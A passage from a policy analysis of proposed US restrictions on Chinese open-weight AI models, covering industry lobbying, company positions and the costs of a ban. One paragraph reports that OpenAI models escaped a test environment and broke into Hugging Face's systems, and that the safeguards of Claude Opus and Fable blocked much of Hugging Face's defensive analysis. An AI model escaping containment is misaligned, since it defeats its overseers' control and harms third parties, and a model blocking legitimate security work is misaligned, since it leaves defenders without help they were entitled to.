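American technology companies lobbied against restrictions. On 24 July, Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared an open letter from 25 companies and organisations asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. Just Security counts 179 AI companies that urged officials not to restrict Chinese open models, with OpenAI, Google and Amazon joining later. Many signatories had a financial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and cloud companies rent computers to them.

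In an industry letter on its website, Microsoft (2026) concedes that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it opposes a ban, arguing that open weights let organisations keep control of their data and avoid being locked into one provider.

Anthropic, which did not sign the letter Just Security describes, opposes a blanket ban on open weights but wants measures to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. Just Security considers such measures an indirect way of removing Anthropic's main open competitors. Anthropic does have that commercial interest, but it also has a legitimate complaint if others trained on its models' answers without permission.

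A ban would cost some adopters much more than others. At the summer prices given earlier, a company producing 50 million output tokens a day would pay about $840,000 more a year for Fable than for Kimi K2.7 Code, though the extra cost would be smaller if a cheaper American model could do the work. According to Tom's Hardware, Coinbase's chief executive said that using GLM and Kimi had helped cut the company's AI spending nearly in half, even as it used far more tokens. Coinbase could afford to go back to American models, but a start-up with the same workload might have to offer its customers less.

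Restrictions on Chinese models could also reduce reliability. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first asked Claude Opus and Fable to help analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked much of the work, according to Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*. It then successfully used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on its own computers. An American open model with the same ability would have worked equally well, and a closed model with special access for defenders might have too, but Hugging Face needed something it could use immediately.

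The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the inquiry examines whether American strategy spares companies a choice between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The House committees' proposed programme for American open models would help, but a strong model takes time to build, while a contract rule can take effect within weeks. If a rule barring federal contractors from using Chinese models came first, they would have to use weaker open models or pay for closed ones in the meantime. Foreign adopters could still use Qwen and Kimi, and would gain another supplier if the American programme succeeded and its models' weights were published.
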